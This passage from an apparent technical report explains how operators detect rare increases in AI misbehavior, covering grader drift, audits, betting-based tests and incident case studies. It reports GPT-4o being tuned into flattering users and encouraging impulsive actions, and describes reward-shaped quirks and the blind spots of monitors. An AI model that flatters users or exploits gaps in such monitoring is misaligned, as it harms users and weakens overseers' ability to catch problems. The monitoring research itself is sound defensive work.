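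Small changes can cause a drift of 1%. The company that supplies the grading model may update it, an engineer may reword its instructions, or users may turn to topics that the model grades less accurately. To avoid deliberate changes, Williams and colleagues set the grader's instructions before a release and use the same ones afterward. When they compared models on an older set of difficult prompts, they had to use recalculated rates for GPT-5 because the graders had changed since OpenAI published the original rates. To recalculate rates, an operator has to keep the original outputs as well as the counts.

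### Missed events

A grader also misses some real events. If it has no false positives but catches only half of the events, this is equivalent to halving the screened volume. At a million outputs a day and one false alarm a year, the delay in detecting a doubling of the event rate rises from 9.8 days to about 16, and users encounter about 32 events instead of 20 before the alarm.

Missed events slow detection more when there are also false positives. Catching only half of the events halves the number of extra flags after the doubling but leaves the number of false flags unchanged, so the information rate falls to about a quarter. With f = 1 in 10,000 and a billion outputs a day, the detection delay rises from 32 hours to about four days.

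The share of events caught can change too. If a model update doubles the rate of misbehavior but makes it harder to recognize, so that the share the grader catches falls from 80% to 40%, the number of flags stays the same. The share also depends on what the grader is given. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the models' written reasoning from the grader, the error in predicting how often models concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An operator who stops storing that reasoning, perhaps for privacy, may therefore see the measured rate change even though the model is the same.

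### A second review of flagged outputs

The most effective remedy for false positives is to recheck every flag with a slower, stricter grader. With f = 1 in 10,000, only 101 outputs per million need rechecking. If this review rejects 99% of the false flags and keeps all the real ones, the number of confirmed flags rises from 2 per million to 3 when the behavior doubles. At a million outputs a day and one false alarm a year, we calculate that the delay in detecting the doubling falls from 138 days to about 15.

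The review also protects against drift in the first grader. A 1% rise in that grader's false-positive rate still adds one false flag per million, but the review rejects 99 out of 100 of these. Drift could be mistaken for a doubling only if the number of false flags that survive the review doubled.

These benefits depend on the two graders making different mistakes. Flagged outputs are the ones any grader is most likely to get wrong, and two AI models with similar training may get the same ones wrong. If the review rejects only 90% of the false flags, 10 per million remain and the delay is 46 days. The review can also reject real events. If each stage misses 10% of the real events that reach it, 81% pass both stages, and the delay with a review that rejects 99% of false flags rises from 15 days to about 19.

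The amount of second review depends mainly on how many outputs the first grader flags. At a million outputs a day, a person who spends a minute on each of the 101 flags needs less than two hours. At a billion outputs a day, there are 101,000 flags, enough to occupy more than 200 people for eight hours each. If the first grader's false-positive rate were 1 in 100, there would be 10 million flags a day at that volume, and an AI model would have to do most of the second review.

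OpenAI monitors its internal traffic in several stages, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first stage uses activation probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal signals and need little compute. An AI reviewer comes next, followed by an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Even with low-compute first stages, the monitoring adds about 20% to compute use, as Constantin reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

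### Random audits of unflagged outputs

A second review that covers only flagged outputs can't recover events the first grader missed, so the operator also has to check unflagged outputs. If the baseline rate is one event per million outputs and the first grader catches half of them, a million outputs contain an average of 0.5 missed events. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged outputs then has a 0.5% chance of finding one. If it finds none, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 unflagged outputs show the behavior, which is 300 times the baseline rate. Finding ten missed events would take about 20 million checks.

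Random audits are still worthwhile because they can reveal large failures. If a new form of misbehavior appeared in one output in 1,000 and the grader never flagged it, an audit of 10,000 outputs would find about ten examples.

Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior would have to be for their automated audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations to find it. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten new kinds. The required rate was about 2.9 in 100,000, or about 20 expected examples in the sample. The audit found no new kind of misbehavior, but that is only weak evidence about behaviors as rare as the one in our example, which would probably appear once or not at all in a sample of this size.

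### Checking the grader on a fixed test set

An operator can distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the model by saving a set of outputs with known correct labels and regrading them at regular intervals. The outputs stay the same, so any change in the flags must come from the grader.

The set has to be very large to reveal a 1% drift. With f = 1 in 10,000, a set of 100,000 harmless outputs produces about ten false flags, and a 1% drift adds 0.1 on average. A set of 10 million produces 1,000 false flags, and the drift adds ten more. In a fresh sample, ten extra flags would be too few to distinguish from chance variation, which is about 32 in either direction. If the set is fixed and the grader is consistent, the same 1,000 outputs will be flagged each time, so the ten new flags stand out. This advantage is smaller with an AI grader that gives different answers on repeated runs.

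Grading 10 million saved outputs takes as much work as ten days of screening for a service that screens a million outputs a day, but only 1% of one day's screening for a service that screens a billion. The smaller service can use a small saved set to catch large errors and rely on the second review for the rest. When it has to replace the grader, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and have people review the outputs that the two versions grade differently.

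The set should also contain real events, to show whether the grader is missing more of them than before. With 400 examples and a grader that catches 90%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. Representative examples are hard to find. Most will be events an earlier grader caught, so the measured share that the current grader catches is probably too high.

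A fixed test set can't reveal grading errors on topics that arose after its outputs were collected. If users start asking about a new drug and the grader marks harmless answers about it as dangerous, the false-positive rate will rise in live traffic but not on the test set. The operator has to add recent outputs from time to time and keep the old ones for comparison.

### Spending a limited labeling budget

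All of these checks draw on the limited time of reliable reviewers, whether people or expensive AI models. Suppose a service produces a billion outputs a day and can get reliable labels for a million of them. With random labeling, detecting a doubling of the event rate would take the usual 9.8 days. But if a score that takes little compute ranks all the outputs, and the top 0.1% contain 80% of the events, labeling only those takes the same million labels and finds 800 events a day at the baseline rate. We calculate that the delay then falls to about 49 minutes.

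OpenAI's LASER method, described on its alignment research blog, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the conversations most worth evaluating. In another post, OpenAI explains how reasoning models can use people's reactions to find conversations in which a model did something wrong, even if the user didn't notice it. Such a signal has to be very strong to help much with an extremely rare behavior. If the behavior occurs in one in a million outputs, a signal that doubles its share among the labeled outputs still gives reviewers only two in a million.

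Selective labeling misses events with low scores, so the operator should reserve some labels for a random sample. If a tenth of the budget, or 100,000 labels a day, goes to random outputs, the operator could detect a doubling from that sample alone in about 44 days, even if every new event had a low score. The two sets of labels need separate detectors, or at least separate expected counts. In an estimate of the overall rate, each event in the random sample represents 10,000 outputs, so a single one could outweigh the evidence from the selected labels.

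Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studies when to buy labels if the monitor sees every input for free. If a rule decides when to label by looking only at past labels, and may label a share b of outputs while nothing is wrong, Cao proves that its worst-case delay is at least about

ln(A)/h + 1/b outputs

where A sets how rare false alarms must be and h is the information in one label. The extra 1/b is the wait for the next label, because the change may come just after the previous one. A rule that also watches the inputs can avoid this wait when a harmful change alters them, since the altered inputs trigger intensive labeling.

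In our example, a service that produces a billion outputs a day and labels one in 1,000 waits only about a tenth of a second for the next label. It waits much longer for a label that shows an event, because even after the doubling, random labeling at this rate finds one only every 500 million outputs. A trigger based on inputs is therefore useful here mainly if it points to the outputs most likely to contain events.

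Inputs can change without causing harm. Cao gives the example of a model trained to predict income in California. The people in Washington, D.C., and South Dakota differ from Californians by similar amounts, but the model's error rate falls from 17.1% to 14.9% in D.C. and rises to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore uses input changes only to decide when to collect labels, and bases alarms on the labels alone.

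This approach can use up the labeling budget on a harmless change. In Cao's experiments, harmless input shifts led the trigger to request almost every label, because its limit had been set on earlier data. At a billion outputs a day, a popular new feature could similarly push demand from a million labels a day toward a billion. An operator can cap triggered labels and recalibrate the trigger once reviewers have found the new traffic harmless, but a real increase in misbehavior in the meantime will take longer to detect.

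## Auditing tests that replay prompts to compare two models

After an update, an operator can send the same prompts to the old and new models and compare the answers, without waiting for users to supply prompts. Because the operator chooses the prompts and how often each one runs, false alarms can't come from a shift in what users ask or from one user repeating a prompt forty times because it elicits misbehavior. But replay can only reveal changes in the model, so it will miss a doubling in misbehavior caused by users finding a new jailbreak.

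OpenAI replays production conversations to forecast rates. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a test that uses replayed prompts to check whether a second model behaves differently from a reference model. The test stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### A bet that the models differ

In their test, an imaginary bettor starts with one unit of wealth and bets that the two models behave differently. Each prompt goes to both models, a scoring function gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, and the bettor gains or loses wealth depending on the two scores. If the models behave alike, the bets are fair and no strategy can make the wealth grow on average, so the wealth is an e-process.

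The rule is easiest to see for a yes-or-no behavior. Suppose the bettor stakes a share c of current wealth on the second model misbehaving more often. After each prompt, the wealth is

multiplied by 1 + c if only the second model shows the behavior

multiplied by 1 − c if only the reference model shows it

unchanged if both show it or neither does

If the two models are equally likely to misbehave on a prompt, the first two outcomes have the same probability, so the average wealth doesn't change. This is true of every prompt, so the mix of safe and risky prompts doesn't matter. With c = 1/3, three events from the second model and one from the reference model bring the wealth to (4/3)³ × 2/3, or about 1.58.

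In a fair game that starts with one unit, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long the test runs or how often anyone checks it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes within a single agent run to stop runs that are likely to fail.

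The test needs few prompts when the behavior is common. If the reference model misbehaves on 10% of prompts and the second model on 20%, the best stake is 38% of the wealth. With that stake, we calculate that the wealth reaches 20 after about 160 prompts on average.

Richter and colleagues replace the fixed stake with a small neural network that learns from earlier answers which scores distinguish the two models. The game stays fair because the network places each bet before it receives the next scores. The test responds to any difference in the distribution of scores, so it can also flag a second model that has become less toxic. An operator who wants to ignore small differences can set a tolerance ε. The test then divides the wealth by e^ε after every prompt, so the wealth grows only if the difference is larger than ε.

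### Results on toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues believe they were the first to apply sequential testing to shifts in model behavior. They took three open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) and removed their safety training by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers. They saved ten versions of each model during fine-tuning and used an automated toxicity rater to compare them with the original. With α at 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that differed more from the original.

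Each of the three original models was compared with itself 24 times, using up to 4,000 prompts, to measure false alarms. The betting test raised one false alarm in these 72 runs. An ordinary significance test, repeated at the 5% level after every batch of prompts, raised four. These counts are too small to show that one method is better, but only the betting test has a false-alarm guarantee that covers repeated checks.

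They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and writing code. All five versions became more toxic. The most toxic was the one trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. The test flagged all five versions in every run when the tolerance was set to the difference that new sampling settings alone would cause.

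For translation, the test compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model of similar size, and found a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. With a higher tolerance, it found no difference between larger models from the same two families in ten runs of up to 600 prompts.

All these shifts affect a large share of answers. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test was not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. A one-in-a-million behavior presents the same difficulty. Even the strictest tolerance in their toxicity tests, 0.0038, is at least 3,800 times the difference that would result if the behavior's rate doubled, so the operator would have to set the tolerance to zero to detect the change.

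### Bets started at every moment

A single bet suits a comparison that begins right after an update, but it suits continuous monitoring poorly because a bettor with a fixed stake gradually loses money while nothing has changed. The wealth would take a long time to recover after a change, as a log-likelihood ratio does without resets.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by starting a new bet with one fresh unit at every step and adding up the wealth of all the bets:

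new total = (1 + old total) × payoff of the latest bet

This is the Shiryaev-Roberts rule with a betting payoff in place of the likelihood ratio, and for the same reason, raising an alarm when the total reaches A gives an ARL of at least A steps. Replacing the total with its largest term gives a version of CUSUM.

This guarantee doesn't require a full model of the data. The observations can be dependent and their distribution can vary, as long as, before the change, no bet is favorable given the earlier observations. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average was at most −1 before the change. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, the detector flagged an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned.

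For a one-in-a-million behavior, the natural bet is the likelihood ratio from earlier sections, which doubles the total at each event. The e-detector allows the chance that an output shows the behavior to vary, as long as it never exceeds one in a million before the change. This weaker assumption still fails when events cluster.

### An ARL or a limit on ever raising a false alarm

Which of the two guarantees holds depends on how much money the bettor may put in. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows that putting in a full unit at every step guarantees an ARL. If the starting amounts instead shrink over time so that their total never exceeds one unit, an alarm threshold of 1/α limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α.

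The stricter guarantee makes detection slower, because a bet that starts late has little money and must grow more to trigger the alarm. Saha and Ramdas prove that the extra delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the time before the change. We applied their suggested amounts to the running example, with a million screened outputs a day, known rates and α at 5%. A doubling that begins after 1,000 days takes about 32 days to detect, and one that begins after 10,000 days takes about 39. With an ARL of one year, the delay is about nine days in both cases.

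If the operator doesn't know either rate, the average delay under the stricter guarantee is infinite. A detector with this guarantee must usually stay silent forever if the rate has been at the doubled level from the start. A limited stretch of earlier data at the baseline rate can't rule out that the rate was always doubled, so there is always some chance that the detector never raises an alarm. Saha and Ramdas therefore prove only that the delay is short with high probability.

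The stricter guarantee makes sense for a single decision, such as whether to approve an update. A monitor that runs for years will probably have to keep running after some false alarms anyway, and a guarantee on the ARL instead lets it detect late changes sooner.

### Betting without a reference model

Replay doesn't work if the old model is no longer available, or if the operator wants to watch real traffic. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) extends e-detectors to a single stream of text or images. The method replaces the reference model with a small calibration set of observations from before the change. At each step, a classifier trained on the stream so far estimates what has changed and scores the next observation. The bettor gains if this score is higher than the average score in the calibration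 set.

They tested the method on three kinds of data:

| Data | Change | Observations before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | 50 and 300 |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64%, or white crowns from 30% to 95% | 50 and 300 |
| Clinical notes drafted by AI, with doctors' edits | The vendor updated the model in February 2026 | 100 and 150 |

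Zhou and colleagues measured delay as the number of observations from the change to an alarm or the end of the stream, so it could not exceed 300 for reviews and photographs or 150 for notes. Detectors that learned what to look for were generally faster than those that tracked a fixed feature. For reviews, the fastest used a language model to propose questions such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. For notes, where the update changed many things at once, detectors that used numerical summaries of the whole text did better. The proposed questions were still useful for diagnosis, and answers to one showed that the share of drafts with unneeded non-clinical information had fallen from 93% to 60%.

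The ARL guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. In simulations, 30 observations were enough, but they wouldn't be for very rare events. Thirty outputs would almost certainly contain no example of a one-in-a-million behavior, so the estimated baseline would be zero and the bettor would never lose. If a bet on this behavior staked half the wealth, as in these experiments, we calculate that a detector meant to average one false alarm a year at a million outputs a day would raise one after about 12 days. A calibration set would need about 100 million outputs to contain 100 events.

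### Detecting any change behind an interface

Customers who use a model through a company's API often can't tell when the company has changed it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect such changes with prompts that make a model almost equally likely to begin its response with either of two tokens. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts always produce the same first token, but the first token for these "border inputs" varies between two or more. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, after which only one of the tokens appears.

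The method finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers vary. It samples each one 50 times as a reference, then repeats five prompts three times each at every check. Chauvin and colleagues tested it on nine open models that they had altered by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise. A changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and 87% of the time when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest competing method that also used only the output text cost $67 a year for similar accuracy.

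They also watched 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirms one of these changes, in which requests for one Mistral model were redirected to another. The other seven may be real too, but without such records nobody outside the companies can be sure.

An alarm therefore means different things under different methods.

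| Method | What it watches | What an alarm indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Richter and colleagues | Scores for a chosen behavior from two models | The behavior differs between the models, for better or worse |
| Shin and colleagues | A chosen score in one stream | The average score has risen |
| Zhou and colleagues | Features learned from text or images | The content has changed, harmfully or not |
| Chauvin and colleagues | First words of answers to a few prompts | The model or its software has changed |

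Only the first two detect a change in harmful behavior, and only if the score measures harm. The last two are still useful as triggers. A customer could check border inputs every hour at very little cost and run an expensive test for harmful behavior only after an alarm.

### Choosing prompts for a one-in-a-million behavior

Replaying random prompts doesn't make rare events more common. If one model misbehaves once in a million answers and the other twice, the two models together produce an average of 0.012 events over 4,000 prompts. In almost 99% of such tests, neither model misbehaves and the bettor's wealth never changes. We calculate that a bettor with the best stake needs about 18 million prompts on average, or 36 million answers, to reach a wealth of 20.

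The operator can do better by choosing prompts that are more likely than average to produce the behavior. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows the behavior. This probability can be far above zero even if the model usually refuses the prompt. They estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model's word probabilities.

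To forecast the risk in a larger set of prompts, they use a result from extreme value theory. If p is the elicitation probability exceeded by only one prompt in n, then for large n

−ln(−ln p) ≈ a + b ln n

They fit a and b to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set and extend the line to larger n. Each tenfold increase in n then shrinks −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 100,000. Then −ln p falls by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. Three more tenfold increases in n bring it to 6.7, so the riskiest prompt in a million would produce the behavior about once in 780 answers.

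Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then forecast the highest probability of one specific harmful answer for each substance. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, not just the riskiest, was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk twice as often. They didn't test what happens when real users send different kinds of prompts from those in the test set.

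The forecast estimates how risky the worst prompt will be without identifying it, so the operator still has to find risky prompts. The prompts behind past events are a good place to look. Suppose that one prompt in 2,000 is risky, with a one-in-1,000 chance of producing the behavior, and that risky prompts account for half of all events. Then half of the prompts behind past events are risky, and replaying them all gives a rate of about 1 in 2,000, 500 times the rate in random traffic. The other half mostly produced an event by chance. Sampling 3,000 new answers to each prompt would reveal at least one event for 95% of the risky prompts and for hardly any of the others. The operator should then measure the baseline on a separate set of answers, because the ones used to select the prompts make it look too high.

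The next table shows what the operator gains if selection raises the rate from one in a million to one in a thousand and a change in the model doubles both rates.

| | Random prompts | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for the betting test, α = 5% | 18 million | 18,000 |
| Answers needed to observe 100 baseline events | 100 million | 100,000 |
| CUSUM delay at a million answers a day, one false alarm a year | 9.8 days | 40 minutes |
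| Evidence left if the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers | about 1% | 93% |

A service limited to 1,000 replayed answers a day would detect the doubling in 9.8 days, as fast as if it screened a million random outputs. The last row may be too optimistic, because harmless answers to risky prompts are probably harder to grade than ordinary ones.

The main objection to replaying selected prompts is that the model's behavior may change only on other kinds of prompts. Suppose the selected kind accounts for half of all events, and an update triples the event rate only on the other kinds. The overall rate doubles, but the replayed prompts show no change. Prompts taken from past events are especially likely to miss a new form of misbehavior, since it has no past events. The set also becomes less representative if developers train the model to behave well on those prompts.

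The operator can guard against this by watching both streams. Suppose it screens a million live outputs a day and replays 10,000 selected prompts, with one false alarm a year from the two detectors together. Each detector then needs an ARL of two years instead of one, which lengthens its delay by the time in which about 1.8 events are expected at the baseline rate. We calculate that the replay detector then flags a doubling on the selected prompts in about 1.7 days, up from 1.6. The live detector flags a doubling of the overall rate in 11.6 days, up from 9.8, whether the model or its users caused the increase. The operator can also test the prompt behind each new live event for the replay set.

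## The Claude routing bug of 2025: a change found late

On August 5, 2025, a bug at Anthropic began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to wrongly configured servers, and some users received worse answers. Engineers deployed a fix 30 days later. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the date and size of the change, so readers can compare the actual delay with a calculated one.

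| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests start going to servers meant for a coming version that reads much longer inputs |
| Early August | Some users complain of worse answers |
| August 25–26 | Two unrelated bugs start to affect answers |
| August 29 | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads requests across servers sends more of them to the wrong ones, and complaints jump |
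| August 31 | The misrouted share reaches 16% in the worst hour |
| September 4 | Anthropic deploys a fix |
| September 16–18 | The fix reaches all platforms |

Anthropic began investigating in late August, after complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic doesn't give the date engineers identified the routing error. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened a formal incident in the first week of September. On September 9 it announced that the bug had run from August 5 to September 4, and thanked users whose detailed reports had helped isolate the faults.

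The 0.8% figure understates how many users the bug affected. During the incident, about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

### Why Anthropic noticed late

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks by engineers, and tried each change on a small group of users first. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

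As a rough calculation, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the model normally gets 80% right, and misrouting halves the chance of a right answer. If 0.8% of questions are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.32 percentage points, which is hard to detect because the standard error of the score is about 1.3 points. The benchmark would need about 60,000 questions for the fall to be twice the standard error. At the peak, with 16% misrouted, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which would be clear with 1,000 questions.

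Even a very large benchmark would miss the bug if its questions went straight to correctly configured servers. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors, which suggests its earlier evaluations did not cover the whole path a user's request takes.

User complaints did cover that path, but Anthropic found the early ones hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, it had no clear way to connect them with recent changes, and it did not immediately suspect the change made that day. The two later bugs made the diagnosis harder. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's description of "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". But those bugs began 20 days after the first, so they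 can't explain why nobody found it before then.

Anthropic's privacy rules were another obstacle. They limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. These limits probably slowed diagnosis more than they needed to slow detection, because an automated grader can count bad answers without an engineer reading them, if the company's rules allow such grading.

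### How soon a CUSUM would have raised an alarm

Suppose Anthropic had taken a random sample of Sonnet 4 answers every day and correctly labeled each bad one. It has not published the usual share of bad answers or the share among misrouted requests, so both have to be assumed. If 1% of answers are normally bad and half of the misrouted ones are, the overall share after August 5 is

0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 50% = 1.39%

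A sample of 10,000 answers a day then contains 139 bad ones on average instead of 100. We calculate that a CUSUM designed for this increase, with one false alarm a year, would flag it after about a day. The next table shows results under other assumptions.

| Answers normally bad | Misrouted answers that are bad | Increase in bad answers | Delay with 1,000 labels a day | Delay with 10,000 labels a day | Delay with 100,000 labels a day |
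|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 79% | 2.2 days | 7.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 1% | Half | 39% | 6.5 days | 24 hours | 3 hours |
| 1% | A tenth | 7% | 64 days | 14 days | 2.3 days |
| 5% | Half | 7% | 22 days | 3.9 days | 13 hours |

In every case except a mild fault with only 1,000 labels a day, the alarm comes on average before August 29, when the misrouted share began to rise. The 64-day delay in that case assumes that the share stays at 0.8%, but it rose, so the real alarm would have come sooner. The detector that takes a day in the second row would have taken about 45 minutes at the 16% peak.

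The last row also roughly describes a grader that wrongly flags 4% of good answers when 1% of answers are bad, but a small drift in that grader could cause the same alarm.

After an alarm on August 6, Anthropic would still have had to investigate and fix the bug. It took a week or two to get from the start of its actual investigation to the first fix. At that pace, an alarm on August 6 would have led to a fix by about August 20, before the change that made the misrouting worse. For every million daily requests to Sonnet 4, the bug misrouted about 8,000 a day, or 192,000 in total by August 29.

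With 10,000 labels a day and the assumptions in the second row, the CUSUM would also typically have dated the change to within several hours. Engineers could then have started with the changes made around August 5, instead of trying to match a month of complaints to a month of releases.

Complaints could have served as a substitute for labels, though a poorer one. Suppose users normally send 100 complaints a day and that rises by 39%. If complaints arrived independently, a CUSUM would flag the rise in about a day, as it does with 100 bad answers a day. But complaints come in waves, because users read each other's posts and react to product news. If their daily variance were ten times their mean, dividing the log-likelihood ratio by ten to compensate, as in hospital surveillance, would lengthen the delay to about 6.5 days.

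Because the routing was sticky, counting bad answers per user would have given a much stronger signal than the overall count. Suppose the operator samples 1,000 users a day and labels ten answers from each, for 10,000 labels as before. If misrouting lasts for a user's whole session, about eight of these users are on the wrong servers, and about five of those eight get at least five bad answers. If bad answers were independent and made up 1% of the total, a user would have only about a one in 40 million chance of getting that many. Hard tasks would make such users more common in practice, so the operator would first have to measure how often they normally occur. Even so, a detector that counted them would probably have raised an alarm on the first day.

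Anthropic could have detected the routing error without labeling any answers if it had logged which type of server each request needed and which type it reached. Mismatches should have been close to zero, so a handful would have been enough to raise an alarm. InfoQ reports that Mike Hearn made a related criticism on Hacker News, objecting to the apparent lack of unit tests for one of the other bugs and to Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations. Routing checks and unit tests are fast and precise, but they catch only the faults that engineers think of in advance. Counting bad answers is slower, but it also catches unanticipated faults if they make enough answers worse.

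With answers labeled as good or bad, even a simple detector would have been fast enough. A better statistical rule might have saved a few hours, but the delay lasted a month because Anthropic had no reliable count of bad answers, which any rule would have needed.

### Warnings before the GPT-4o update

OpenAI found a harmful change much faster in April 2025, although it had ignored warnings before the release. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

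Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's update also introduced a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial judged the model by the same kind of ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting the harm this reward may have caused. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the misleading result. A CUSUM on user ratings would probably not have helped either, because people can prefer answers that flatter them.

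### Later incidents in 2026

Anthropic's evaluations again missed a decline in quality in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces users' complaints to three changes. One was a deliberate reduction on March 4 in how much its models reasoned by default, which the company reversed on April 7 after users objected. Another was a bug introduced on March 26. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days later, on April 10, after taking more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

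The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for employees to reproduce. It affected only sessions that had been idle, so an average over all sessions would have diluted its effect. If one session in 20 had been idle and the failure rate doubled only in those sessions, the overall rate would have risen by just 5%, assuming the same baseline in both groups. A separate detector for the idle sessions would have measured the full doubling.

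The third change, on April 16, was an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm. When engineers later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they reversed the change on April 20. If the drop was three percentage points on a test that the model normally passes 70% of the time, each version would have to attempt about 1,900 independent tasks for the drop to be twice its standard error.

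By contrast, OpenAI measured a harmless habit in its models early but explained it late. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed odd mentions of goblins and asked colleagues to include "goblin" in their check. They found that the word's use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, and first connected it to the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4, about four months later.

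A reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality caused the increase by favoring answers that mentioned such creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses. The habit then spread to responses without the personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentions increased again in that model.

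A word search makes almost no grading errors and can cover all traffic. We calculate that a CUSUM designed to detect a 175% increase, with one false alarm a year, would have flagged the increase in about seven minutes at ChatGPT's July 2025 volume, even if "goblin" had originally appeared in only one answer in a million. Someone would still have had to choose the word in advance and decide that an increase was worth investigating.

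### How far these faults were from one in a million

From its first day, the misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests was 8,000 times as common as a one-in-a-million behavior. Under the assumptions in the second row of the table, 10,000 labels a day would have contained 39 extra bad answers. If the behavior in our example doubled in frequency, the same number of daily labels would contain one extra event every 100 days. The month it took to fix the bug is therefore evidence of poor measurement, but only weak evidence of how quickly anyone could detect a change in very rare events.

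On one platform, the same bug did come close to that limit. Between August 27 and September 16, fewer than four in a million Sonnet 4 requests (0.0004%) on Google Cloud's Vertex AI went to the wrong servers. If half of those answers were bad, and 1% of all answers were bad without the bug, then the bug raised the number of bad answers per million from 10,000 to at most 10,002. With a perfectly known baseline and a billion labels a day, a CUSUM with one false alarm a year would take at least 17 days to flag this increase, almost as long as the 20 days the misrouting lasted.
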